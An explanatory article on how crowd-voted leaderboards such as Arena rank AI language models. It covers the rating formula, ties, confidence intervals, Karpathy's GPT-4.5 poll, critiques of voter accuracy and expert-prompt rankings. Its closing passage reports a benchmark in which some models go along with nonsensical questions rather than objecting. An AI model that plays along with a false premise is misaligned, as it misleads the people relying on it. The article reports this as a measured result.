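# Can crowd votes rank AI models that are more capable than the voters?

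## How blind votes become a ranking

A crowd-voted leaderboard ranks AI language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) by the preferences of the people who use them. Visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models, read both answers and, with no answer key, vote for the one they like better. A statistical model then turns the votes into a rating for each AI model, and the leaderboard lists the AI models in order of rating. A typical benchmark instead uses a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

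The best-known leaderboard of this kind started in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The company behind it, which has the same name, reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes across separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web development and other uses. AI developers widely cite its rankings, and some test unreleased models on it under code names.

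### One battle

A vote begins with a prompt. The site doesn't supply any, so people ask whatever they want. One visitor, for example, wanted a list of things to do with a girlfriend in Lille. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that set out the method, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted the early prompts into about 600 clusters, including poetry, programming, medical questions and travel plans. The largest cluster held about 1% of the prompts.

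The site sends the prompt to two models and shows both answers without names. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". They can vote for either answer, for "tie" or for "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until they can pick a winner. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It then draws a new pair of models for the next question. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that both new models receive the winning answer from the previous round as context.

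A battle is one such comparison, made up of a prompt, two anonymous answers and one vote. A decisive vote is a vote for one of the two answers, rather than for "tie" or "both are bad".

Visitors who knew that an answer came from a famous laboratory might vote for the laboratory, so Arena tries to count only blind votes. According to its *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor cast it before the models' names appeared, and votes from a separate mode, in which visitors pick the two models themselves, do not count. Some visitors try to identify the models by asking them who they are. Arena removes those conversations with a filter, and they made up less than 4% of votes when its *Leaderboard Changelog* described the filter in July 2025.

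Since May 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning one in ten ordinary single-model chats into a battle between two randomly drawn models. If the visitor skips the vote, Arena discards the battle, so this source contains only decisive votes.

### From votes to ratings

The obvious way to rank the models would be to count how often each one wins. That would favor whichever models happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared two at a time. It assigns each model a single rating R and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On Arena's scale, which borrows its units from the Elo ratings of chess players, the formula is:

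P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. If A is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.1), about 91%, or odds of ten to one. The gaps between leading models are far smaller. On 22 November 2026, the top model on the text leaderboard was 7 points above the second and 26 above the tenth, according to Arena (2026).

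| Rating gap | Odds for the higher-rated model | Its expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
| 26 points | 1.16 to 1 | 53.7% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A model with a 7-point lead thus wins about 51 of every 100 decisive votes. A model's preference margin, δ, is how far its share of the decisive votes is from one half. At 7 points δ is 0.010, and at 26 points it is 0.037. For small gaps, each rating point adds roughly 0.14 of a percentage point to the leader's share.

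A computer finds the ratings by searching for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. Until December 2023, Arena used the chess rating method itself, in which each game moves the two players' ratings up or down and recent games count for more. That method suits people, whose skill changes, but most language models stay the same after release. Because Arena also has the whole history of battles, it switched to a fit in which the order of the votes makes no difference, and this gave steadier ratings. The Bradley–Terry formula also accepts extra terms, and Arena uses some of them for style control, its adjustment for features such as an answer's length and formatting.

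Giving each model a single rating assumes that its results against some models predict its results against others. Suppose A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%. The gaps are then 100 points each, so A is rated 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. Real votes may not match this prediction, because the rating averages over different opponents and prompts. A model that excels at code but writes dull poetry will do better against some opponents than its rating implies and worse against others, depending on what people ask.

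Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the formula's predictions. Arena rescales its fitted numbers and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic". Because the scale is arbitrary and nobody has marked the answers, a rating of 1,500 does not correspond to any share of questions answered correctly.

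Under the rule Arena adopted in December 2023, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. If A wins 35 of 100 battles, B wins 30 and the other 35 are ties, A has 53.8% of the decisive votes, which corresponds to a gap of 27 points. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 52.5% and shrinks the gap to 17 points.

Whether that shrinkage is right depends on what a draw means. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that it usually means the models are equally good. They studied three sets of battles from the site, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. If draws reflected equal strength, closely rated models should draw more often, but they scarcely did. The prompt mattered more. Draws were about 37% more likely on the prompts an AI model graded easiest, and about 35% more likely on those with the most objective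 answers. Ratings that ignored draws also predicted the outcomes of later battles slightly better, by 1–3% in relative terms, even though those outcomes still included draws.

### What the interval covers

Every rating rests on a limited sample of votes, and another week's visitors would have produced slightly different numbers. Arena therefore prints a confidence interval beside each score, such as ±6. The example accompanying LMArena's published ranking code uses a 95% level, which means that if one collected the votes afresh many times and recomputed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rating that an unlimited number of such votes would give. More votes make the interval narrower, so new models tend to have the widest ones. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

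Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If three models are rated 1,510, 1,503 and 1,490, each give or take 6, the first interval runs from 1,504 to 1,516 and the second from 1,497 to 1,509. These overlap, so the votes don't establish that either model is better, and both take rank 1. The third interval ends at 1,496, below both of the others, so that model takes rank 3.

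This rule is cautious, and the ties it produces are easy to overinterpret. If two ratings have independent errors and a margin of 6 points each, the difference between them has a margin of about 8.5 points. A 10-point gap would then be larger than chance could readily explain, even though the two intervals overlap. An overlap is also no evidence that two models are the same, since the votes so far may simply not settle which one voters prefer.

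The interval accounts for chance variation in who voted and what they asked, but not for the possibility that voters as a group misjudge the answers. If most visitors overlook the same kind of mistake, a million more votes from similar visitors will give a very precise estimate of their preferences without correcting for that oversight.

### Preference and capability

Arena measures preference, meaning which answer voters choose. This differs from capability, which is what a model can get right or complete, as shown by checked answers or finished tasks. Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, made this distinction when they sorted tests of language models by whether they rely on a ground truth or on human preference, and put their own site under preference. When they presented the project at ICML, a machine learning conference, they named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure.

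Even when a question has a right answer, the vote can fail to show which model is more capable. In one battle from the 2024 paper, a student pasted in a multiple-choice question about the life cycle of plants. GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, replied with only the correct option. Llama-2-13B-chat, a small model from Meta, gave the same option and two paragraphs of explanation. A student in a hurry might vote for the short answer, and a student revising for an exam might vote for the explanation, but neither vote would show which model is better at biology.

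Still, people tend to prefer correct answers to wrong ones when they can tell them apart, and the case for treating Arena's ranking as a guide to capability depends on this tendency. To test it, Chiang and colleagues gave Berkeley graduate students, who served as experts, a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Their verdicts matched the crowd's in 73–83% of cases, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The experts agreed with one another in 79% of cases for one pair and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues concluded that crowd votes agreed well with expert judgment, which did much to establish the leaderboard's credibility.

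That conclusion was reasonable for the models of the day, which made errors that an ordinary user could see without training in computer science. When a visitor asked for a snowman version of the game hangman, GPT-4 wrote a program that ran. Llama-2-70b-chat, a larger version of the model in the expert check, returned a list of steps and no program.

Even then, the crowd fell short of the experts by about 5–10 percentage points of agreement, which Chiang and colleagues attributed mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The win rates also differed. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time, and the two experts preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. Under the rating formula, that is a gap of about 250 points for the crowd and about 370 and 330 for the experts. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap was about 200 points for the crowd and about 270 and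 370 for the experts. The sample is small, so all these numbers are imprecise, but all four expert figures are higher than the crowd's. The crowd's votes put the models in the right order but closer together than the experts' careful checking did. This is an example of rating compression, in which ratings lie closer together than the models' differences in capability would suggest. It did little harm in 2024 because a 200-point gap is still easy to see.

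In the same paper, Chiang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, this time with an AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games but only 53% on movie recommendations. One prompt in the movie group asked which of two films came out first. Both models gave the right years in almost the same words, and the judge called it a tie, as it did for the two lists of things to do in Lille. GPT-4's large advantage in capability hardly showed on the movie prompts because they didn't require it.

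The founding result held for models that often failed at what people asked, in ways people could notice. Models have improved a great deal since, so they may no longer fail often, or people may no longer notice when they do. What happens to the ranking when both answers are good enough for the person who asked, or when one is better but the voter can't tell which?

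## The case that voters can no longer see the difference

As AI models improve, more prompts get two good answers, and the remaining mistakes tend to be harder for people to spot. Skeptics of crowd voting believe the leading models have reached this stage, so most votes between them now depend on something other than the substance of the answers.

### A formula for one vote

The formula below is this reference's own illustration, with made-up inputs. It is not a measurement of what happens on Arena.

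Take two AI models, A and B, where A is the more capable, and count only decisive votes. The shared-success rate, s, is the share of prompts on which both answers are equally good in substance. On the remaining prompts one answer really is better, and the voter notices this with probability d, the detection rate. The chance that a voter sees a real difference in any given battle is therefore (1 − s)·d. When that happens, A wins with chance w, which is below 1 because even the more capable model sometimes gives the worse answer. In all other battles the voter has only style to go on, meaning features such as length, formatting, warmth and confidence, and A wins with chance t. A's share of the votes is then:

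P = (1 − s)·d·w + [1 − (1 − s)·d]·t

With w fixed at 0.85, suppose first that the models differ on half of all prompts (s = 0.5), that voters notice 80% of those differences (d = 0.8), and that style favors neither side (t = 0.5). Out of 100 battles, 50 contain a real difference, and voters notice it in 40. A wins 34 of those 40. The other 60 battles split evenly, so A wins 64 in total, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points.

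If both models then improve until they differ on only one prompt in ten, and the differences become so subtle that voters notice only 30% of them, 1,000 battles will contain 100 real differences, of which voters notice 30. A wins 25 or 26 of those battles and half of the other 970, which gives it 51.05% of the votes and a lead of 7 rating points. If voters also slightly prefer B's style, so that A wins only 48% of those 970, A's share falls to 49.1% and B moves ahead.

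| Situation | s | d | t | Votes decided by style | A's share | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences are common and easy to see | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 60% | 64% | 100 points |
| Differences are rare and hard to see | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 97% | 51.05% | 7 points |
| The same, but B has slightly the better style | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 97% | 49.1% | −6 points |

The right model still ranks first even when its lead falls from 100 points to 7. The reversal is more damaging, and it is easy to cause when differences are rare and hard to see, because B then takes the lead with anything over 51.1% of the votes that style decides. B would need more than 73% if differences were common and easy to see.

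Style could just as well help the more capable model. If A won 52% of the style votes instead of 48%, it would lead by 21 points instead of trailing by 6. A small change in how appealing the answers look would thus shift the gap by 27 points, about the distance between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard.

The formula leaves out the tie button, which people who see no difference can use instead of picking a winner. If half of them used it, A's 51.05% would stay the same and its 49.1% would rise to 50.1%, practically level, because Arena splits ties evenly. Ties therefore weaken the effect of style but add no information about substance. The skeptics' argument depends on many voters picking a winner even when they have missed the real difference. That is at least possible, since most votes in the battles that Tang and colleagues studied were decisive.

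### Equal models or unseeing voters

The formula also exposes a difficulty for anyone who wants to use close ratings as evidence, the skeptics included. The quantities s and d enter it only as the product (1 − s)·d. Very different situations can have the same product, and then they produce the same votes. With w at 0.85 and t at 0.5, all three of these put A ahead by 7 points:

| What is going on | s | d | (1 − s)·d | A's share |
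|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models are nearly equal, and voters notice every real difference | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 51.05% |
| The models differ on one prompt in ten, and voters miss most of the differences | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 51.05% |
| The models differ on most prompts, and voters notice almost nothing | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 51.05% |

The small gap is accurate if the models are nearly equal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that this is roughly true for ordinary chat. But if voters notice almost none of the differences between answers, the small gap badly understates A's lead. A's answer would be better on 51% of prompts and B's on 9%. A grader who noticed every difference and split the equal pairs evenly would put A about 155 points ahead.

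The votes don't determine even the product. If A's style alone won it 51.05% of the votes, the leaderboard would show the same 7-point lead without any voter noticing a difference in substance. Collecting more votes would measure A's share more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether that share came from style or substance.

To separate s from d, someone has to check the answers. The graduate students in the 2024 experiment did this on a small scale. They judged answers that the crowd had already judged, so s was the same for both groups, and they preferred the stronger model more often than the crowd did. In terms of the formula, the crowd had missed some real differences or had let style outweigh them. The models were far apart in capability, so the experiment doesn't show whether voters miss more when models are close. On that question, the skeptics' best-known example concerns two models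 from the same company.

### Karpathy's poll

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimated that the model used about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, and remarked that the improvements were hard to see. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, compared the step to the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with everything about 20% better and no single leap to point to.

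Karpathy then tested this impression on his followers on X. He posted five prompts, each with one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model, and asked people to vote for the better answer. He planned to reveal which model was which after eight hours, according to *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price*, a news report on the launch. Karpathy called the older model GPT4, but *GPT4.5*, a review of the new model, identifies the older one as GPT-4o.

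The older model won on four of the five prompts. GPT-4.5 received 56% of the votes on the first and 43% on the second, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5*. On the other three, it received 35% for inventing a literary genre that blended cyberpunk, magic and ancient mythology, 35% for a poem by a nostalgic retired search engine, and 36% for the to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome, according to Investing.com's *GPT-4.5*.

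Karpathy had found GPT-4.5's answers better in all five cases, and the result surprised him. He suggested that the new model might appeal to "high-taste testers", according to *not much happened today* (2025) in AI News, a newsletter that summarizes online discussion of AI. In *Becoming a High Taste Tester*, swyx explains the phrase as AI laboratories' slang for influencers who judge new models by testing them in inventive ways. Karpathy's suggestion implied that most voters could not recognize the better tone, cadence and creativity he saw in GPT-4.5.

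Voters in this poll evidently did see a difference between the models, and most of them preferred the older model's answers, though people often cite the poll as proof that the public can't tell strong models apart. Voters who saw no difference would have split roughly evenly. If just 200 people had voted by tossing coins, a 35–65 split would come up less than once in ten thousand polls. GPT-4.5 averaged 41% over the five prompts. For the formula to give that result without voters recognizing any difference in quality, t would have to be 0.41, a much stronger pull of style than the 0.48 in the example above.

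According to the "high taste" explanation, one answer was better and most people preferred the other. This is a bolder claim than saying voters couldn't tell the answers apart. An expert could test it on a question with a right answer by checking the responses. No such check exists for a black hole's to-do list, so the claim rests on the judgment of the people who are supposed to have taste. Mowshowitz, who liked GPT-4.5's writing, saw the danger that "taste" would come to mean whatever people with taste prefer.

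Experienced users disagreed with one another. Nabeel Qureshi, a commenter Mowshowitz quotes, found the difference between the two poems stark. Mowshowitz sided with the public on four of the five prompts. He also asked Claude to guess which model had written each answer, which answer the public had chosen and which was better, and its replies looked random to him. The researcher Jeremy Howard argued that awkwardness, not taste, explained the votes.

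Another reply was that the paired answers were nearly alike and equally weak, with stand-up comedy that wasn't funny and poems that were childish or didn't scan. Mowshowitz similarly thought that in the three cases where he preferred the older model's answer, both answers were bad and one was "modestly less awful". If that is right, the poll is weak evidence about whether people can recognize a better answer, because it hardly offered them one. In the formula, Karpathy's explanation corresponds to a low d and this reply to a high s, and we can't tell from the poll's percentages which is correct.

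The poll also covered only five pairs of answers, however many people voted, and Karpathy had chosen the prompts. In OpenAI's own broader comparison, reported in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), human testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o in 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries across three categories. Those are leads of about 48, 49 and 94 points on Arena's scale. According to the podcaster Nathan Labenz, the highest figure was for professional queries, and the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30.

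These results are compatible with Karpathy's. If GPT-4.5 had a 57% chance of winning each prompt, it would win at most one out of five about 11% of the time. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it published only the percentages, not who the testers were or what they asked. Mowshowitz found the win rates fairly low and wished that OpenAI had given testers an "about the same" button or set aside the questions GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. Either change would have given some indication of s.

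The same announcement shows a clear gap on questions with known answers. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% and GPT-4o scored 53.6%. Writing a nostalgic search engine's poem doesn't require that knowledge, so votes on the poems could hardly have revealed the difference.

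Arena's own voters soon disagreed with Karpathy's followers. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4.5 entered the leaderboard the week after its release, in first place in most categories, including creative writing, and that it also led under style control. Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, tied for first place overall. Arena's voters, who asked their own questions, had put the newer and more knowledgeable model at the top, which is a reason not to generalize from Karpathy's poll to other crowds.

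The math ranking from that debut gives the skeptics a better argument than the poll does. GPT-4.5 was also first in Arena's math category, yet in OpenAI's tests it solved only 36.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students, while the company's small reasoning model o3-mini solved 87.3%. Arena allows models to share first place, but a ranking that tracked mathematical ability would have put o3-mini far ahead of GPT-4.5. The gap may not have shown up in the votes because most visitors asked math questions that both models could answer, or because they couldn't tell which answers were right.

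In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy described an "evaluation crisis" and wrote, "I don't really know how good these models are right now." He had turned to informal tests like his poll because he no longer trusted the standard benchmarks, but he now feared that the informal tests were misleading too, since they used few examples and invited confirmation bias. He still considered Arena roughly acceptable but thought its signal was declining because AI companies had begun to fit their models to it. That is a different complaint from saying that voters can no longer tell the models apart.

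### Errors that voters let through

Surge AI does blame the voters. In its critique of the leaderboard, it claims that visitors skim two answers for about two seconds and click on the one that looks more impressive. It says its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that free public votes are worthless.

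That figure is hard to interpret. Someone who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would disagree with a careful grader half the time, so 52% would mean that the votes carried no information. This could be true of votes between closely matched models, but not of the leaderboard as a whole, because it separated GPT-4-Turbo from Llama-2-13B. The figure could also result from how Surge AI picked the votes or treated ties, which it doesn't explain. For example, a grader who called most pairs equal would disagree with most decisive votes, however sensible the voters were.

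The two battles Surge AI describes are more informative. In one, a visitor asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer said Dorothy speaks it when she first sees the Emerald City, and the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117. The losing answer pointed out the difference.

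The voters could have caught both mistakes. They could have multiplied 9 by 13 themselves, and a search would probably have settled the question about Dorothy. They missed the errors because they didn't check, and a low detection rate caused by not checking has little to do with how capable the models are. Voters as careful as the students in the 2024 experiment would catch more of these errors.

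Two examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show why it would. On Arena, the person who asks the question also votes on the answers. People ask factual questions largely because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to judge the responses. They also vote before acting on the advice. The visitor with the cake pan would have learned which answer was right only after voting, by seeing whether the batter fit the pan.

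Surge AI also argues that length, bold headings and emojis sway voters who don't check for accuracy, and that these voters prefer confident wrong answers to correct ones stated plainly. Measuring how strongly such features affect votes would take larger samples. The argument here depends only on the weaker claim that something other than accuracy decides the vote when nobody checks the answers.

### When the judge is the weaker player

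Landgrebe and Smith (2026) present the most general form of the skeptical view in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical queries, not how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. Their point about long tasks is fair for most battles, in which someone reads two replies and moves on.

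Landgrebe and Smith don't give enough support for the word "persuasive." They collected no new votes and rely on an earlier study by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result, and that the site had shown closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones. Those practices can distort a ranking even if every voter is a perfect judge, so they don't show that voters fall for bad answers. The paper's larger purpose is to argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and it discusses leaderboards to discount rising scores as evidence of progress.

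The software engineer Sean Goedecke has a similar doubt about human judgment but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* (2025), Goedecke worries that people will overlook real progress. Most people thought GPT-5 was disappointing when it came out in August 2025. Three months later, Goedecke considered it very strong at agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task with tools and little supervision, and preferred a version of it to the alternatives. Goedecke had used it on real work and found that it got more of the hard problems right.

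Quick tests had not revealed this, and Goedecke explains why they have become less useful. People used to expose models' weaknesses by asking questions such as where a ball is if someone puts it in a box and the box in a pocket. Current models answer these correctly, and the trick questions they still fail are less informative about how strong they are. The same problem affects a popular drawing test, in which models draw a pelican riding a bicycle. If one model places the pelican's feet correctly on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it isn't obvious which has done better.

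Goedecke trusts a slower method, in which people give the model a problem they are already working on and compare its solution with their own. It takes time because they have to work on the problem themselves. Otherwise, Goedecke writes, "you will have no idea if the model's solution is any good or not". Arena voters have usually just typed a question and haven't tried to answer it.

This argument rests on a more basic claim, that it is much harder to judge someone who understands more than you do than someone who understands less. People who understand less give themselves away by losing track of the discussion or contradicting themselves. But if someone who understands more confuses you, they may be right about something you can't follow, or they may be talking nonsense. Goedecke, who would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s, compares this to watching chess engines improve with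 no objective measure of their strength. They would seem to get better quickly until they beat him every time, and then seem to stop improving, even though modern engines have about double the rating of those from the 1980s.

If AI models follow the same course, people will see rapid improvement until the models match them, then a plateau, even if progress continues at the same pace. This gives the skeptics a reason why d would fall as models improve, which the formula simply assumed, but it doesn't show that d has fallen. A real slowdown would look the same to people who can't follow what the models are doing. Goedecke also concedes that people may find this explanation unsatisfying when strong models still visibly fail at some things.

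The comparison with chess fits only some Arena prompts. A beginner can't tell which of two grandmaster moves is stronger, but can see which of two engines wins when they play each other. Goedecke's spectator can't tell which engine is stronger because they all beat him and he never sees them play each other. Arena voters can be in the same position when they ask for legal advice or an explanation of an unfamiliar theorem. But when a voter asks for a game and one of the two programs doesn't run, the voter can see which model did better. How far the skeptics are right depends on how many votes come from each kind of prompt.

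## The case that votes still separate models on the right prompts

Visitors bring difficult work to the site as well as everyday requests, and defenders of crowd voting say that votes on the difficult work still reveal clear differences between models that appear equal overall. They can hold this view while accepting that many everyday requests may no longer separate the best models and that visitors may overlook some errors.

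### A test with no top score

A benchmark with 500 questions can't separate two models that both answer all 500 correctly. In a conference talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Peter Gostev (2026) of Arena argued that votes don't have this limit. Arena's text leaderboard had by then tracked about 700 models and collected more than 5.5 million votes. "There will always be one model better than the other," he said, so visitors can keep choosing between models after a fixed test can no longer separate them. They can also ask for more as the models improve.

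Gostev's other reason is that visitors can bring a whole task and judge the result. Benchmark designers have to reduce a job to narrow questions they can mark, which leaves out most of what matters to the person doing the job. For example, when Gostev asked models to build computer games, the mechanics were incoherent and the games were neither interesting nor challenging. He knew of no good benchmark for these failings, but anyone who plays the games will notice them.

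Ratings can keep rising indefinitely, but voters' ability to judge may not keep up. If people respond to better models by asking for things they can't assess, the models' answers will differ more often, but voters will notice a smaller share of the differences. Gostev's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that are hard to do but easy to judge, such as making a fun game.

### How often visitors reject both answers

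Leading models still get some requests wrong, though the skeptics assume they answer most requests about equally well. Visitors' use of the "both are bad" button gives some idea of how many. Gostev counted how often they used it in battles among the 25 highest-rated models, so that weak models couldn't inflate the figure. The rate was roughly 17–20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It fell to about 12% after o1, OpenAI's first such model, and to about 9% by the time of the talk. Gostev thought 9% was high for pairs of good models.

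Visitors rejected both answers more often on expert software prompts, such as a request to refine an AI agent so that it could run every day without supervision. The rejection rate on these prompts fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

These rates come from a changing set of questions. Gostev said that prompts had changed a lot since the early days and that people now expected more. He suspected that the rate rose in some categories because requests had become harder rather than because models had become worse. If visitors still asked the questions they asked in 2023, they would presumably reject fewer than 9% of pairs today.

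A falling rate could also mean that mistakes have become harder to see, since a visitor who believes two wrong answers won't call them bad. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the rate fell by very different amounts in different subjects. In mathematics it started at 25–27% and dropped steeply, and tests with known answers show that models became much better at mathematics in those years. It fell far less in medicine, finance and law. If voters were simply becoming easier to fool, the rate should have fallen sharply in those fields too, because few people can check medical or legal advice on the spot. This argument is rough, because Gostev gave no figures for the three fields and the difficulty of requests may have risen faster in some subjects than in others.

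Votes against both answers are also indirect evidence for the defenders. Such a vote doesn't separate the two models, but it shows that strong models still have room to beat one another in ways visitors would notice. If one model learns to handle a request that all of them used to fail, it should start winning those battles.

### What happens on expert prompts

Arena has sorted its prompts by difficulty since 2024. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, began with a category for hard prompts. It checked each prompt against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and the need for technical accuracy (*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, 2024). About a third of all prompts pass this filter.

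Arena Expert, which Arena introduced in November 2025, is much stricter. It keeps only 5.5% of prompts, chosen for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. Arena then ranks models using only the battles on those prompts.

A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' ratings on expert prompts with their ratings on general ones, using style control for both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored almost the same on general prompts (1460 and 1465), but Opus 4.5 led by 105 points on expert prompts (1545 to 1440). Under the rating formula, Opus 4.5 would win 49% of decisive votes against Grok 4.1 on general prompts and 65% on expert ones.

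LMArena calls the difference between a model's expert and general ratings its "expert advantage":

| Model | Expert advantage |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking version | +57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking version | +52 |
| GPT-5 series, o3 and o4 models | +14 to +35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +9 |
| GPT-4.5 | −17 |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | −29 to −39 |
| Gemma models (Google's open models) | −33 to −70 |

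In the skeptics' formula, harder prompts lower s, the shared-success rate, but they might also lower d, the detection rate, because hard answers are harder to judge. If style favors neither model and Opus 4.5 wins 85% of the battles in which voters notice a real difference, as in the earlier examples, a 65% share means voters noticed one in about 42 of every 100 battles, compared with close to zero on general prompts. So if style doesn't explain the new gap, any loss in voters' ability to judge was much smaller than the gain from asking harder questions.

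The general ranking could hide such a gap because expert prompts are rare. If they make up 5.5% of the votes between these two models, winning 65% of those votes instead of 48% raises Opus 4.5's overall share by only 0.9 of a percentage point, or about 6 rating points. Without the expert prompts, Grok 4.1's general lead would have been about 11 points instead of 5. The near-tie came mostly from prompts on which visitors had no strong preference or slightly preferred Grok.

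The pair LMArena picked was unusually striking, though. Opus 4.5 had the largest expert advantage of all 139 models, and the largest of so many results is usually due partly to luck. It had also joined the text leaderboard only five days before the date of the data, so its expert rating probably rested on few votes. Its thinking version and Sonnet 4.5 also gained, which suggests that much of the effect was real. But most models moved less. The median thinking model gained 15 points on expert prompts and the median non-thinking model lost 9, a 24-point difference that would turn an even match into 53–47.

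A change in order between the two boards also doesn't by itself show that expert prompts separate the top models better. Some models that are level on general prompts can be far apart on expert ones, but the reverse can happen too. A better test would compare the spread of ratings among all the top models on both boards. Arena says the expert board does produce sharper separations, and others can examine that claim because Arena has released the history of its published leaderboards as a public dataset.

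It is also unclear whether the separation has lasted. Newer models have since overtaken both of these. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered the general ranking for 16–22 November 2026 at 1503, the same rating as the company's much older Claude Opus 4.6. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. Expert ratings for those models would be a good test of the defenders' case, but IT之家 doesn't give them, and the December 2025 comparison can't replace them.

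### Whether the expert votes are right

A 105-point gap shows that voters distinguished between two models, but not that they preferred the more capable one, because expert prompts, like the others, have no answer key.

Some of LMArena's figures agree with tests that have answer keys. GPT-4.5, which the general crowd had put first in mathematics despite its weak competition results, loses ground on expert prompts, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and its successors gain. Google's Gemma models, which are smaller than its flagship Gemini models, do much worse on these prompts than their general ratings suggest. If the expert votes reflected only a different taste in style, their frequent shift toward models that do better on checked problems would be a coincidence. GPT-4.5's result is also some evidence against the idea that demanding users would appreciate it more than the public did.

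The agreement is loose. Reasoning at length usually helps with hard problems, but the thinking version of Opus 4.5 gained less than the ordinary one, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had an expert advantage of −11. Either there were too few votes to measure these smaller differences, or visitors wanted something besides correctness from the answers. The figures support using expert votes to identify large differences in capability, but give little evidence about whether the first-placed model is better than the second.

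Who casts the votes matters a great deal, and Arena's descriptions of the voters vary. *Studying the Frontier* says the prompts come from "expert users", and an Arena help page says "expert contributors" created them. According to the changelog, however, Arena identifies these prompts by their reasoning depth and specificity, which are features of the prompt rather than of the person who wrote it. A tax-law specialist and a student pasting in a tax-law exam question could send the same words. Both would then vote, but only the specialist would be likely to notice a subtle error.

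One remedy is to find out what voters do for a living. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, runs a rival leaderboard called Showdown and takes users' most recent job titles from their résumés. It has used these titles to sort 108,176 battle prompts by profession. Researchers could use this data to check whether lawyers and non-lawyers prefer different models on legal questions. A job title is only a rough guide to what a voter knows about a given question, since lawyers also ask about medicine and baking.

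Even a specialist can't always judge an answer right away. The visitor who wanted an AI agent to run every day without supervision would need to run it for several days to know whether the changes worked. A specialist reading the two answers may notice an obvious flaw in the design, but will probably miss a fault that appears only on the fourth day.

Gostev's side project, BullshitBench, shows how a prompt can expose a large difference in substance and still produce unreliable votes. It puts about 155 nonsensical questions to AI models and has another model grade whether they object. One question asks how much of the variation in how often a team releases software is due to its indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. Claude Sonnet replied, "You can't meaningfully measure this." Gemini first objected but then called both features "strong proxy variables" for things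 such as engineering culture. The latest Claude models did best overall, while the GPT and Gemini models went along with the nonsense about half the time.

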